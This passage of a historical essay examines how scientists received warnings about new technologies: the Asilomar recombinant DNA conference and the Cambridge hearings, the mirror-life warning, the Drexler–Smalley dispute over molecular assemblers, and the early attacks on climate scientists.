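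Critics who did not attend the meeting got little attention. Science for the People, an organisation of left-wing scientists and activists, sent an open letter that participants received on the third morning. The signers wrote that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the technique alone, and wanted the halt to continue until the public had a say. Nobody put the letter up for formal discussion. Several of the signers were molecular biologists, including Jonathan Beckwith of Harvard, whose team had been the first to isolate a gene. Berg had invited Beckwith, who did not come, so the organisers had not excluded every critic.

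That evening a panel of lawyers spoke. Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had asked Berg for an invitation, explained how courts might hold scientists liable if their experiments hurt someone. He added that the secretary of labor might have the final word on laboratory safety. Scientists who were used to dealing with NIH, which paid for their work and consulted them about its rules, disliked the idea of labour inspectors. Dworkin recalled that points elementary to any lawyer struck the scientists as "novel, shocking and frightening". Berg believed the session dramatically changed the conference's outcome, because people who had been ready to carry on as before now accepted that they had to recommend something. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who favoured caution, was dismayed that his colleagues seemed more worried about lawsuits than about giving somebody cancer.

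The working groups had drafted their restrictions before the lawyers' panel met, so the lawyers cannot have produced them, but they probably made it harder for participants to leave without agreeing on some. The organising committee spent the night writing a statement, which it planned to present as its own, without a vote, because it expected to lose one. Brenner asked for a vote the next morning, and only four or five people opposed the final version, among them Watson, Cohen and the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg.

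Some of the support may have been shallow. Anderson voted yes because he had not had time to consider the issues and felt he could not be completely negative. Cohen objected to approving a text whose wording he had not seen. He said afterwards that people who disagreed had been afraid to say so, and that "a steam roller had taken over". Cohen was on the losing side and had plasmid work at stake, so he had reason to criticise the vote. But the organisers were also surprised by the result, which suggests that the private arguments had been less one-sided than the vote.

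The participants had agreed that most experiments could resume under safeguards matched to their danger, but that the most dangerous should wait. A new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the next day.

### The Cambridge hearings

Fredrickson remembers the first press reports from Asilomar as respectful, but Time describes scare headlines that alarmed the nation. The *Boston Globe* did refer to *The Andromeda Strain*, a popular novel about a deadly microbe. Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings within two months.

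The NIH committee spent more than a year turning the Asilomar statement into permanent guidelines. In *Dealing With Experts*, Park and Thacher (1977) complain that most of the committee's members already used the technique or planned to. Park and Thacher belonged to Science for the People, so their account is partisan, but other biologists had similar worries. In 1975, 48 biologists petitioned NIH to protest the committee's weakening of a draft. According to Science for the People's *Gene Implantation*, NIH told the committee to reconsider, and the committee adopted a new version in December. The Asilomar participants had ignored outside criticism, but at this stage it had some effect.

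The guidelines came out in the summer of 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* sets out the two scales on which they graded experiments:

- Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, with airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. A P3 laboratory kept its air pressure low so that air flowed in and not out.
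- Biological containment ran from EK1, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to EK3. From EK2 upwards, researchers had to use crippled strains of which about one bacterium in 100 million could survive outside. For EK3 they also had to confirm the strain's safety by feeding it to animals.

Anyone who wanted NIH money had to comply. Private companies did not, although in practice they generally followed the rules.

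In Cambridge, Massachusetts, a city councillor learned at a thinly publicised Harvard University meeting that the university wanted to build a P3 laboratory. A local newspaper covered the plan, and hundreds of people crowded into hearings at city hall. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* describes a protester's sign reading "No recombination without representation!" and Mayor Alfred Vellucci comparing the research to releasing Frankenstein bugs into the sewer. The council halted P3 and P4 experiments in the city for three months, later extended the halt to six, and appointed a citizens' review board.

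The board worked very differently from the hearings. Its members included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer, a homemaker and two physicians, and none did this kind of research. They met for more than four months and heard 75 hours of testimony from NIH officials, advocates of the technique, laboratory technicians and critics. They recommended allowing the research under stricter conditions than NIH required. Laboratories would have to check whether their organisms were escaping, and the city would have its own biohazards committee. The council wrote these recommendations into law and narrowly rejected an indefinite ban on P3 and P4 work.

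Sheldon Krimsky, who served on the board and later wrote a history of the controversy, thought the board had proved that ordinary citizens could master a technical dispute. He was judging his own work, but the board's conclusions were moderate, and scientists who had predicted disaster if the public got involved were wrong about Cambridge, which became a world centre of biotechnology.

The insiders had obtained a worldwide halt within months, and then national rules that they largely wrote and could relax without going to Congress. The outsiders in Cambridge affected only one city but gained more control there, through a law, extra monitoring and a place for citizens in the decision. Vellucci's alarm helped to fill the hearing room, but it did not persuade the board to ban the work. The outsiders also depended on the insiders, who had told the public that the technique might be dangerous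 and whose NIH rules classified Harvard's proposed laboratory as one for riskier experiments. Because some biologists dissented, the board heard expert witnesses on both sides.

The critic Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist at Columbia University, was hard to dismiss as an outsider because his measurements had helped Watson and Francis Crick work out the structure of DNA. He mocked Asilomar as a meeting where arsonists had formed their own fire brigade. In a letter to *Science* in 1976, he warned that nobody can recall a new form of life once it is loose, and he wanted scientists to stop using bacteria that live in people, such as *E. coli*. Singer and Berg answered him in the same journal, so his argument was not ignored, but *E. coli* remained the standard host. His scorn cannot have helped him persuade the researchers he mocked. However, his demand would also have required them to give up the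 organism they knew best, which is enough to explain why they refused.

### Scientists withdraw the warning

By 1977 members of Congress had drafted several bills to control the research, and protest had become more theatrical. Beckwith's *Recombinant DNA* (1977) recounts that opponents from the activist Jeremy Rifkin's People's Business Commission staged what the media called "Vietnam era protest" at an Academy forum that March. Supporters could be just as abusive. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* calls the critics "political demagogues and professional doomsayers".

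That June most of the molecular biologists at another Gordon Conference publicly declared that earlier warnings, including their own, had been exaggerated. As Park and Thacher point out, the bills alarmed the biologists, who therefore had a motive to play down the danger. They also had new reasons to think the danger was small. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, the same year, specialists concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut microbe. Because the evidence and the political threat arrived together, it is hard to know which did more to change the biologists' minds.

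None of the federal bills became law. Berg gives much of the credit to money, especially the founding of the biotechnology company Genentech and its first sale of shares, after which nobody in Congress wanted to prohibit a promising industry. The share sale came in 1980, after the bills had failed, so it cannot have been decisive, though the prospect of new drugs may well have mattered earlier. NIH began to relax its guidelines substantially at the end of 1978. By 2015 few restrictions on ordinary experiments remained, and nobody had documented any harm to public health from the experiments.

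### Why scientists accepted the warning

The 1974 halt is good evidence that people are more willing to consider a warning made with restraint. Eminent researchers asked for limits on work in their own field, gave their reasons in a journal, accused nobody and did not exaggerate what they knew. Their colleagues complied, although the committee had no power to punish them. Fear of legislation does not explain this well, since Kennedy held his hearings only the following spring.

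Critics with less standing had less success. Krimsky writes that scientists had mostly ignored the ethicists and environmentalists who raised concerns about genetic engineering before 1974, and the Asilomar participants set aside the letter from Science for the People. But these critics asked for more than the Berg committee did. They wanted the public to help decide what scientists could do, and a polite Nobel laureate might have failed with the same request. The contrast shows little about the effect of tone because the groups differed in their demands as well as their standing.

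Nate Soares argues for courage on the grounds that listeners judge a warning by whether the speaker acts on it. The Berg letter also fits this argument. Berg had given up an experiment before he asked anyone else to, so he could write calmly about a danger without seeming insincere. This supports Soares's point about consistency between words and actions, but not the idea that a speaker must sound frightened.

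But the researchers gave up less than it seemed. The halt lasted about seven months and did not affect most experiments. The field was also small enough for its leaders to know one another. Pollack admitted that he was free to worry because his own career did not depend on the technique, and that otherwise he would probably have found an excuse not to. Berg noticed that scientists readily saw dangers in other people's experiments but not in their own. Cohen quarreled with the committee partly over this, because cancer virologists had proposed restricting plasmid research.

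Scientists also didn't need to believe strongly in the danger to comply with the halt. Berg said that most of his committee thought the experiments carried little or no risk, but that nobody could put the probability at zero. Scientists can take up a warning by changing what they do while still doubting that anything bad will happen. A longer or wider halt would have been a harder test of their beliefs, and Watson's change of mind after half a year suggests that some would have resisted it.

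The threat of regulation matters more in explaining Asilomar. Baltimore warned the participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. Brenner told them repeatedly that doing nothing would look selfish and bring in the government. The lawyers then described the consequences participants could face personally. People who think conduct is secondary can reasonably argue that the participants' interests decided the vote, although biological containment also gave scientists a technical reason to change their minds.

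The same interests worked against the warning two years later. In 1975 biologists hoped that admitting a danger would keep legislators from intervening, but in 1977 they could see legislators quoting the admission back at them. Several who had led the effort regretted it. According to an official at the National Science Foundation, Singer said she would not touch another public policy issue for a hundred years. The threat of regulation seems to encourage scientists to be candid about risks only while they expect this to prevent regulation.

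### The charge of self-regulation

Krimsky's main criticism of Asilomar is that the people who wanted to do the research also decided how dangerous it was. Berg invited few specialists in public health and no one to represent environmental interests. The organisers also refused the plasmid working group's request to publish its full report, because readers might take it for a minority opinion. Krimsky thinks they wanted to keep control of the issue, much as scientists use boundary work to protect their independence.

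Berg and Baltimore reply that the narrow agenda made agreement possible. Biologists could settle how to contain a bacterium, but they had no special competence to decide whether anyone should alter human genes. They think later attempts to hold a similar conference on embryonic stem cells failed because that dispute was religious and moral. Berg also argues that the scientists won public trust by raising the problem themselves. Even Krimsky concedes that the organisers might have lost control of the issue if the process had been more open.

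In one respect these insiders overstated the danger, although if they were self-interested we would also expect them to play it down. Anderson thought they overestimated the risk of accidents because so few of them had ever worked with dangerous microbes. If more experts on infectious disease had been invited, the rules might have been looser.

The critics have the better case on weapons. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it emerged that Soviet scientists had used recombinant DNA to engineer biological weapons. The geneticist George Church thinks the Asilomar participants should have worried about deliberate misuse. The conference would hardly have stopped a secret military programme, and Baltimore believes that natural germs still make more promising weapons. But the organisers left out the hazard that proved real and spent most of the conference on accidents that never happened, so the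 acceptance of their warning does not show that they had picked the right danger.

### Mirror life

Biologists gave a similar warning about their own field in December 2024. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, and all known organisms build their proteins and DNA from only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, which recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria would probably not infect it. Adamala and her colleagues asked scientists not to create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed that it was safe, and asked funders not to pay for attempts. They did not object to making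 individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

Like Berg, Adamala was giving up her own research, since she had been working towards a mirror cell. In other ways the group avoided the faults that Krimsky found in Asilomar. It included immunologists, ecologists and biosecurity specialists as well as people who build synthetic cells, and it published a technical report of about 300 pages for others to check. It also disclosed the danger without waiting for someone to work out the answer, unlike the wartime physicists, who calculated in private whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

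Few scientists had to cancel an experiment they were ready to run, because the researchers who requested the restriction thought that nobody could build a mirror bacterium for at least another decade. But they set no date for lifting it, and it may be harder to lift than the 1970s restrictions on recombinant DNA. Biologists then could test how poorly a crippled strain of *E. coli* survived, whereas nobody can test a mirror bacterium without first making one. If the restriction holds into the 2030s, when breaking it may be possible and profitable, that will be better evidence that scientists have accepted the warning than their agreement now.

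In February 2025 scientists and others discussed mirror life at Asilomar, at an anniversary summit organised by the historian Luis Campos of Rice University. This time the organisers put biological weapons on the programme and invited a wider range of people. The participants issued separate appeals instead of a single set of rules. That fits Berg's belief that a narrow agenda made agreement possible in 1975, although nobody in 2025 had experiments on hold until the meeting reached a decision.

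## Molecular nanotechnology: conduct or feasibility?

The American engineer Eric Drexler warned about machines that nobody had built, whereas the biologists who signed the Berg letter warned about experiments they could already do. Most chemists came to think that Drexler's machines would never be built. He had also taken his ideas to the public early, spoken harshly of his critics and supported cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Chemists may have rejected his warning because of this conduct, or only because the machines looked impossible.

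### Assemblers and grey goo

Drexler's molecular assemblers would build almost anything the laws of nature allow by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right position to join. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote his 1986 description of a factory smaller than a living cell, with conveyor belts inside and arms outside. One assembler might have a million atoms and as many as ten thousand moving parts.

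The arms could also build another assembler, which could then build more. If each copy took a thousand seconds, one assembler would become about 69 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. Drexler coined the name "grey goo" for the fear that self-copying machines would use up everything living things depend on and wipe out all life, including humanity.

Drexler presented the hopes and dangers of molecular nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book for general readers. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) summarises the hopes as manufacturing without pollution, something close to immortality, and the settlement of the solar system. The book also warned that replicating assemblers "pose basic threats to people and to life on Earth". Drexler did not ask for a halt, because he thought somebody would inevitably build assemblers. He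 argued that the danger of abuse made it urgent for the United States and its allies to do the research.

The hopes and the warning both depended on assemblers, so a chemist who thought assemblers impossible had no reason to fear grey goo. The warning could even look like promotion for the technology. The physicist Richard Jones, who took part in these debates, found it curious that the technology's greatest enthusiasts did the most to publicise its worst consequences. *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* (Jones, 2011) cites the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's argument that discussing the ethics of a speculative technology makes people think it more likely to arrive.

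### From *Engines of Creation* to Bill Joy

Drexler published a technical paper in 1981, before he wrote for the public. The paper, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, proposed that engineers could design proteins to make molecular devices, then use those to build better ones. But McCray, in *California Dreamin'*, describes Drexler's early writings as long on enthusiasm and short on scientific detail. Drexler supplied much more detail in *Nanosystems* (1992), based on his MIT doctoral thesis, but magazines had already been writing about him for years.

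Drexler's strongest support came from the computer industry in Silicon Valley, where he and his wife, Christine Peterson, set up the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare society for nanotechnology. Peterson thought programmers liked the idea that they could do with atoms what they already did with bits. Publishers gave *Nanosystems* an award as the best computer science book of its year. Chemists engaged with his ideas much less. When the journalist Simson Garfinkel (1990) published a technical critique, the magazine that printed it told readers that such critiques had been "nonexistent in the public discourse".

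In November 1998 Drexler spoke at his institute's annual conference, where more than 120 of the roughly 300 attendees came from universities or government laboratories. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) reports that he began by saying his mentor, the artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky, had recommended rudeness as a way to advance science. He then attacked his critics, insisted that "there is no controversy" about who was right, and called the absence of cryonics from American health policy a "national disgrace". Nobody stood up to argue. Some listeners were clearly annoyed, but the one quoted in the article objected to utopias rather than rudeness.

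President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a large federal research programme, in January 2000. According to McCray, the scientists and officials who planned it had largely ignored Drexler's contributions. Most of the money went to chemistry, materials and electronics research that did not involve assemblers.

That April, Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought grey goo to a much larger audience. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He wanted scientists to give up research on technologies that can copy themselves. In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) answered that these technologies were inevitable, and proposed ethical guidelines and oversight instead.

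### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, was a leading advocate of the national initiative. In his September 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he asked how soon Drexler's robots would arrive and answered "never" in the subtitle.

Smalley's argument began with the way atoms bond. The electrons that hold one atom in place are sensitive to the position of every other atom nearby. A robot that inserts an atom therefore has to control all the neighbouring atoms too, and would need an extra arm for each of them. He thought this created two problems:

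- The fingers would be too fat. They would have to be made of atoms themselves, and the space in which the reaction takes place is only about a nanometre, or a billionth of a metre, across. All the fingers needed to control the reaction would not fit.
- The fingers would be too sticky. An atom that a finger had picked up would bond to it, so the robot often couldn't let go of the atom in the right place.

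Hal Finney (2001), who posted long excerpts from the article online, remarked that it held nothing new for people who already knew Smalley's criticisms.

Drexler answered in a 2003 open letter that assemblers would position whole reactive molecules, not single atoms, and would neither have nor need the fingers Smalley described. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living cells, have no such fingers, and neither do ribosomes, which build proteins.

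*Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, published this letter in December 2003 with three more that continued the argument. Smalley replied that controlling molecules would take even more fingers than controlling single atoms, because molecules contain more atoms. He agreed that assemblers that worked like enzymes could do precise chemistry, but said that known enzymes work only in water and that living things can't make steel, copper or silicon crystals. He said an assembler that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries", and he asked Drexler to describe it.

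Drexler said that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the right molecules together and keep the wrong ones apart, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. The machinery would not need fingers to hold each atom, because atoms stay bonded to their neighbours while molecules react. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers would choose other conditions or another product. According to calculations he cited from *Nanosystems*, suitable reactions could run about a million times a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer.

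Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. The machine would need something like an enzyme around the molecules to guide the reaction. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably without one.

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since his technical work did not propose them. But Smalley had reason to attribute the idea of handling single atoms to him. In his popular account of 1986, Drexler wrote of arms that would build copies of the machine "an atom or a section at a time", and of putting every atom in its place. Far more people had read this account than the technical one, so a critic would naturally attack it.

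Smalley later asked a better question, about which reactions would work, but neither man had an experiment that could answer it. Drexler had calculations, and Smalley had a working chemist's knowledge of how often reactions go wrong. Smalley also took the lack of a working plan as a sign that Drexler secretly agreed with him, which does not follow.

As Freitas and Merkle point out, Smalley's objections concerned building things by positioning molecules, and bacteria already copy themselves by other means. His objections therefore did not show that self-copying machines in general were impossible. Smalley thought a water-based machine would have many weaknesses, but he did not show that it would be harmless. Drexler had by then moved away from the design behind the original fear. He wrote instead of desktop factories that could make more factories but involved no "swarms of roaming, replicating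 nanobots".

### Each accused the other of harming the field

Drexler's first letter accused Smalley of "public misrepresentation of my work" and suggested that he attacked a straw man because nobody had found a valid criticism. Smalley's first reply was more polite. He apologised for any offence and said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had got him started in nanotechnology.

By his last letter, Smalley had lost patience with Drexler, writing "you don't get it" and saying that Drexler lived in a "pretend world". He also accused Drexler and the people around him of having "scared our children". Smalley had given a talk to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston and read 30 of their essays about nanotechnology. Nearly half of the essays assumed that self-copying robots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them.

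Each man thought the other was endangering nanotechnology. Smalley believed frightening stories threatened public support for it. Drexler thought trying to calm people with "false claims of impossibility" would fail and expose researchers to a "destructive backlash". He also claimed that doubts about feasibility had held back American research, and that falling behind in molecular manufacturing would amount to unilateral disarmament.

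The Foresight Institute said that Smalley tried to dismiss Joy's concerns because they threatened government funding. Jones, who was not a follower of Drexler, agrees that fears like Joy's gave mainstream scientists a strong reason to argue in public that assemblers were impossible. But Smalley seems to have held this opinion before Joy's essay, so the essay may explain why he took his objections to a popular magazine in 2001, but not why he had them. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, a 1997 interview evidently with him, mentions both the fat and sticky fingers objections and describes the people working on molecular nanotechnology as "a fan club".

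The exchange probably changed few minds among Drexler's supporters. The sympathetic Center for Responsible Nanotechnology reviewed the letters and concluded that Smalley had failed to show why the technology could not work, according to the Foresight Institute's *CRN*. Drexler complained of "vehement opinions and colorful metaphors" in The Kurzweil Library's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly*. *Clash of nanotech titans*, a blog post from the same month, shows how someone without scientific training might decide between the two men. Its author admitted being unqualified to judge the science, but felt confident enough about politics to question the motives of Smalley's side.

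### Who could speak for nanotechnology

Baum introduces the letters as a debate about whether assemblers are physically possible. In *Bounding an emerging technology* (2011), the management scholar Sarah Kaplan and the historian Joanna Radin think the exchange was also boundary work, in which both men tried to define whose research counted as nanotechnology and who could speak for the field. Smalley presented real nanotechnology as chemistry, which made Drexler an outsider. Drexler presented it as systems engineering, a subject on which a chemist had no special authority.

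Kaplan and Radin call magazines like *Chemical & Engineering News* "para-scientific" media, because they have close ties to scientific journals but also seek readers in other fields. The magazine gave each man space to put his case, under the heading "Point-Counterpoint", whereas a journal might have asked referees to check a particular calculation. According to Kaplan and Radin, such media turned many separate uncertainties about nanotechnology into two opposing positions, which attracted readers and influenced policy and research.

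The debate was about whether assemblers were possible at all, which left little room for some intermediate positions. For example, a chemist could have thought that a few reactions of Drexler's kind would work, and that funders should pay for experiments to find out how many.

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review of molecular manufacturing. The New Atlantis reports that Congress removed a proposed study of it from a nanotechnology bill. The same article describes Mark Modzelewski, the leader of an industry group, insulting Drexler's followers and dismissing his ideas as "fantasies". Smalley's side won the contest over who spoke for the field. But the planners of the national initiative had passed over Drexler years earlier, so the quarrel can at most have confirmed his exclusion.

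### Publicity, disparagement and exclusion

The best-known argument that conduct damaged molecular nanotechnology comes from Luke Muehlhauser, who was looking for lessons that might help funders of research on AI risk. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), he compares it with cryonics. Both fields remained small for decades, and he thinks three things may have stunted them:

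- Their advocates sought a popular audience before they had done much technical work. Scientists in the nearest established fields were irritated to see unproven ideas get more attention than their own research. Some also suspected, wrongly, that the publicity had brought in a lot of money.
- The advocates were dismissive of those same scientists. They thereby antagonised the people most likely to supply them with recruits and research funding.
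- The scientists did boundary work in return, and kept the advocates out.

Muehlhauser's examples of exclusion come mostly from cryonics, where the established experts were cryobiologists, who study how cold affects living tissue. They repeatedly called cryonicists frauds, until the cryonicists threatened to sue. Their professional societies passed over members with links to cryonics for promotion or asked them to resign, and changed the bylaws to keep out new members with such links. Cryobiologists also urged California's funeral regulator to investigate the cryonicists and shut them down. They threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so the cryonicists had to build their own. Muehlhauser took this history from a cryonicist and warns that it may be biased.

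Drexler's case supports parts of this account. He disparaged his critics, and the planners of the national initiative left him out. But he also had links with cryonics. *Engines of Creation* has a chapter on how molecular machines might repair frozen bodies, and in 1999 he was a scientific adviser to Alcor, a cryonics organisation. According to *MIT Technology Review*, this association had damaged his institute's reputation among mainstream researchers. If chemists shunned him because of it, his tone and early publicity may have mattered less than Muehlhauser suggests.

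The publicity also attracted some scientists to nanotechnology. *Engines of Creation* helped bring in Smalley, who attended Drexler's conferences in 1995 and 1997 before becoming his leading opponent. In 1999 he still said that the books had had "a tremendous effect on the field", though he thought Drexler was now "almost a bystander". Publicity alone had evidently not put off the chemists who accepted an invitation to Drexler's conference and then ignored his theory.

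Muehlhauser describes his conclusions as rough impressions and says he is "very uncertain" whether either field would have grown faster if its advocates had behaved differently. He says the slow growth might be "entirely explained" by doubts about whether the technologies could work. People who cite his case studies as a warning about conduct should mention these caveats.

### The case for infeasibility

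Critics could reject Drexler's plan for assemblers without disliking him. The Harvard chemist George Whitesides, who worked on molecular self-assembly, credited Drexler with imagination but said in 1999 that enthusiasm for most of these ideas had if anything declined as scientists learned more about making things at this scale. In *Support for nanobots shrinking*, from June 2003, Kevin Ausman of Rice University said that nobody had "the beginning of a coherent plan" for building Drexler's robots. Smalley also worked at Rice, so Ausman's opinion was perhaps not independent, but he was right that nobody could point to a working device.

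Jones adds that *Engines of Creation* offered little detail on which a laboratory could base a research programme. The most impressive demonstration of moving atoms came in 1989, when IBM researchers used a special microscope to arrange single atoms into the company's initials. Scientists found this hard to build on, and most applications of nanotechnology use quite different methods.

The pattern of support for Drexler fits this explanation too. Computer scientists liked his ideas and chemists did not. Both had seen the same books and heard the same speeches, but chemists knew more about the part of the plan that seemed weakest. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist and close ally of Drexler, said that his colleagues were comfortable with the idea because "You can do it on a computer", and admitted that chemists and physicists would take longer to convince. But the restraint view predicts the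 same pattern, because Drexler had criticised chemists and not programmers.

Doubts about feasibility also don't explain why so few scientists checked whether the plan would work. Jones says that they largely left the validity of Drexler's technical writings "unexamined in their details". He adds that Drexler had impressive qualifications but had never been socialised into any of the relevant scientific communities. Scientists with little time must choose which outsiders to read carefully, and a reputation for rudeness and links with cryonics may have influenced that choice. If so, conduct discouraged chemists from properly examining the plan, though they might have rejected it anyway.

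### What ten fields can show

Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment compared ten fields that each aimed to develop a technology, to avoid relying on single cases. They recorded which of 29 factors were present each year, including funding, prototypes and a prestigious advocate. They also judged when each field became self-sustaining, meaning that it could attract money and researchers without relying on a particular small group. They usually spent only 10 to 20 hours collecting data on each field, and much of it came from Wikipedia and web searches.

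Eight of the fields, including AI, fusion power and RNA vaccines, had become self-sustaining, after a median of 18 years. The two that had not were Drexler's field, which Snodin calls atomically precise manufacturing, and Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, a programme to repair the damage of ageing. Two factors clearly separated them from the others. Both faced opposition from established scientists, and neither had an early prototype, which Snodin and Kinniment defined as a physical device that does at least part of what the finished technology would do.

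The difficulty is obvious when we sort the ten fields by these two factors. The table shows each of the eight successful fields in the year it became self-sustaining, and the other two in 2020.

| | Had an early prototype | Had no prototype |
|---|---|---|
| No opposition from established scientists | 8 fields, all self-sustaining | No fields |
| Opposition from established scientists | No fields | 2 fields, neither self-sustaining |

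Three explanations would fit this table. Hostile experts may have kept away the students and grants that a field needs to build a prototype, as Muehlhauser suggests. The experts may have been hostile because the field had no prototype to show them. Or the goal may have been so ambitious that it both provoked the experts and put a prototype out of reach. To separate these explanations, we would need fields that had hostile experts or lacked a prototype, but not both.

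All eight successful fields got their first prototype after someone began exploring the technology but before the field became self-sustaining. Snodin and Kinniment also found no scientific opposition to any of them in their early decades. So each field went through a period when it had neither a prototype nor opposition and was not yet self-sustaining. This suggests that good relations with other scientists are not enough to make a field self-sustaining, though the fields were also younger then. The data still contain no clear case of a field that the scientific establishment kept opposing after it had a working prototype.

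Individual cases suggest that laboratory results can make up for a lack of early support. The chemist Ned Seeman spent about 20 years building small structures out of DNA, with few others working on the problem, before his results were exciting enough to attract many new groups. RNA vaccines had deadly side effects in animals in the 1990s, and funders came to see them as a dead end. Two scientists solved the problem after around a decade of work. Both cases fit the advice to do technical work before seeking publicity. But the experiments also worked, and Seeman would probably have attracted few followers if his DNA structures had failed to assemble.

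Snodin warns that the choice of fields may have created the pattern. He and Kinniment found it hard to identify fields that had made some progress and then stalled. They probably knew of these two fields through futurist communities, which tend to favour ambitious ideas that mainstream scientists dislike. He considers the data only weak evidence that avoiding scientific opposition matters.

### The risk that scientists did study

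While Drexler and Smalley argued about assemblers, other scientists were asking whether ordinary nanoparticles might be poisonous. These are tiny grains of familiar materials, such as the titanium dioxide in sunscreen. A substance that is harmless in large pieces can behave differently in the body when the pieces are small enough. Researchers could investigate this with existing products and standard methods, and people could take the risk seriously without believing that assemblers were possible.

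In Britain, Prince Charles spoke publicly about nanotechnology, and the government responded by commissioning a study from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. Their 2004 report called for public debate before opinions hardened. The working group included social scientists, philosophers and campaign group representatives as well as eminent scientists. In the United States, federal agencies set up a joint working group on nanotechnology's health and environmental effects, and a 2003 law committed the national initiative to consulting a wide range of people.

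Officials acted partly because they feared a repeat of the European campaign against genetically modified food. Jones says Drexler's visions, and the disasters they suggested, added to the fear of a backlash. Alarm about grey goo may therefore have helped scientists get attention for a more ordinary danger, even though most of them thought grey goo was nonsense.

The public never became very worried about nanotechnology. *Anticipating public reactions to emerging sciences and technologies* (Nerlich, 2018) reports that academics had expected an outcry that never came, "despite of (or because of)" all the efforts to involve people. Public awareness stayed low, and science communication researchers later used the nanomaterial nanosilver to test how rude comments affect readers. A few environmental extremists carried out a bombing campaign against nanotechnology researchers. Governments still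 continued to support work on the risks, presumably because they could get advice from scientists who had nothing to do with the bombers.

Andrew Maynard, who co-chaired the American working group, thinks AI developers should learn from this history. In a 2023 article in The Conversation, he and his co-author Dudley argued that nanotechnology succeeded because its leaders listened to many kinds of people, including some who knew little about the science but understood what it might do. They thought AI policy was much more exclusive, with the White House mainly consulting the heads of AI companies and the Senate hearing mostly from technical experts. They wanted developers to bring in a wider range of people early and often.

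Maynard was partly judging his own work. Nanotechnology might also have done just as well without the consultation, since many of its products were small improvements to existing materials. The openness that he and Dudley praise had limits too, because Congress had dropped the study of molecular manufacturing from the law they credit with bringing in a broad range of voices.

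## Climate science: leaked emails, personal attacks and cautious forecasts

Unlike Drexler, climate scientists had early support for their warning from experts in adjacent fields. Oreskes recounts in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses the research, found strong evidence of human influence on the climate as early as 1995. Public concern, however, rose and then fell. The Journalist's Resource reports from Gallup's surveys that 26 percent of Americans worried "a great deal" about global warming in 2004, 41 percent in 2007 and 28 percent in 2010.

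The evidence did not weaken between 2007 and 2010, so something else must explain the fall in acceptance. Many people blamed the conduct of climate scientists and their opponents. Opponents had spent two decades attacking the scientists, and in 2009 leaked private emails showed some of those scientists behaving badly.

### The campaign of doubt

*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, traces the attacks to a few eminent American physicists and the industries and think tanks that backed them. Some of the same people disputed the evidence on tobacco smoke, acid rain, the ozone layer and then global warming. They could delay regulation as long as legislators thought scientists still disagreed, without having to prove that smoking was safe or that the climate was stable.

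One of the physicists was Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences who had overseen a research programme for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. In 1996 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that scientists had corrupted peer review by changing an IPCC chapter after others had approved it. The chapter's lead author, Ben Santer, had made the changes in response to reviewers' comments. Most newspaper readers would have found an accusation of cheating much easier to follow than an argument about the statistics of temperature patterns.

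Writers disagree about how much the campaign affected the public. Asterisk's *Merchants of Certainty* calls the book a polemic and complains that people now treat uncertainty as denial, when it used to be a reason for cutting emissions. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula say there is little evidence that the misinformation reached the public directly or influenced it much. George Marshall, founder of the charity Climate Outreach, replied that oil companies and think tanks had at least supplied the arguments. He also thought that a confident performer with a good story will always beat a nervous scientist who cannot speak without caveats.

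Researchers have since counted what the opponents said. Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, collected 255,449 documents that 20 conservative think tanks and 33 blogs published between 1998 and 2020. People labelled about 87,000 paragraphs by hand, and a computer model trained on their labels then sorted about 4.6 million. Some 515,000 paragraphs made a contrarian claim of one of five kinds:

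- Global warming is not happening.
- Humans are not causing it.
- Its effects are not bad.
- The proposed solutions will not work.
- Climate science, or the people who speak for it, cannot be relied on.

The blogs made the last kind of claim most often throughout the period. Until 2008, the think tanks made it about as often as they attacked climate policy. Policy became their main target that year, when Democrats were gaining power in Washington. The think tanks did both more often than they flatly denied that the climate was changing.

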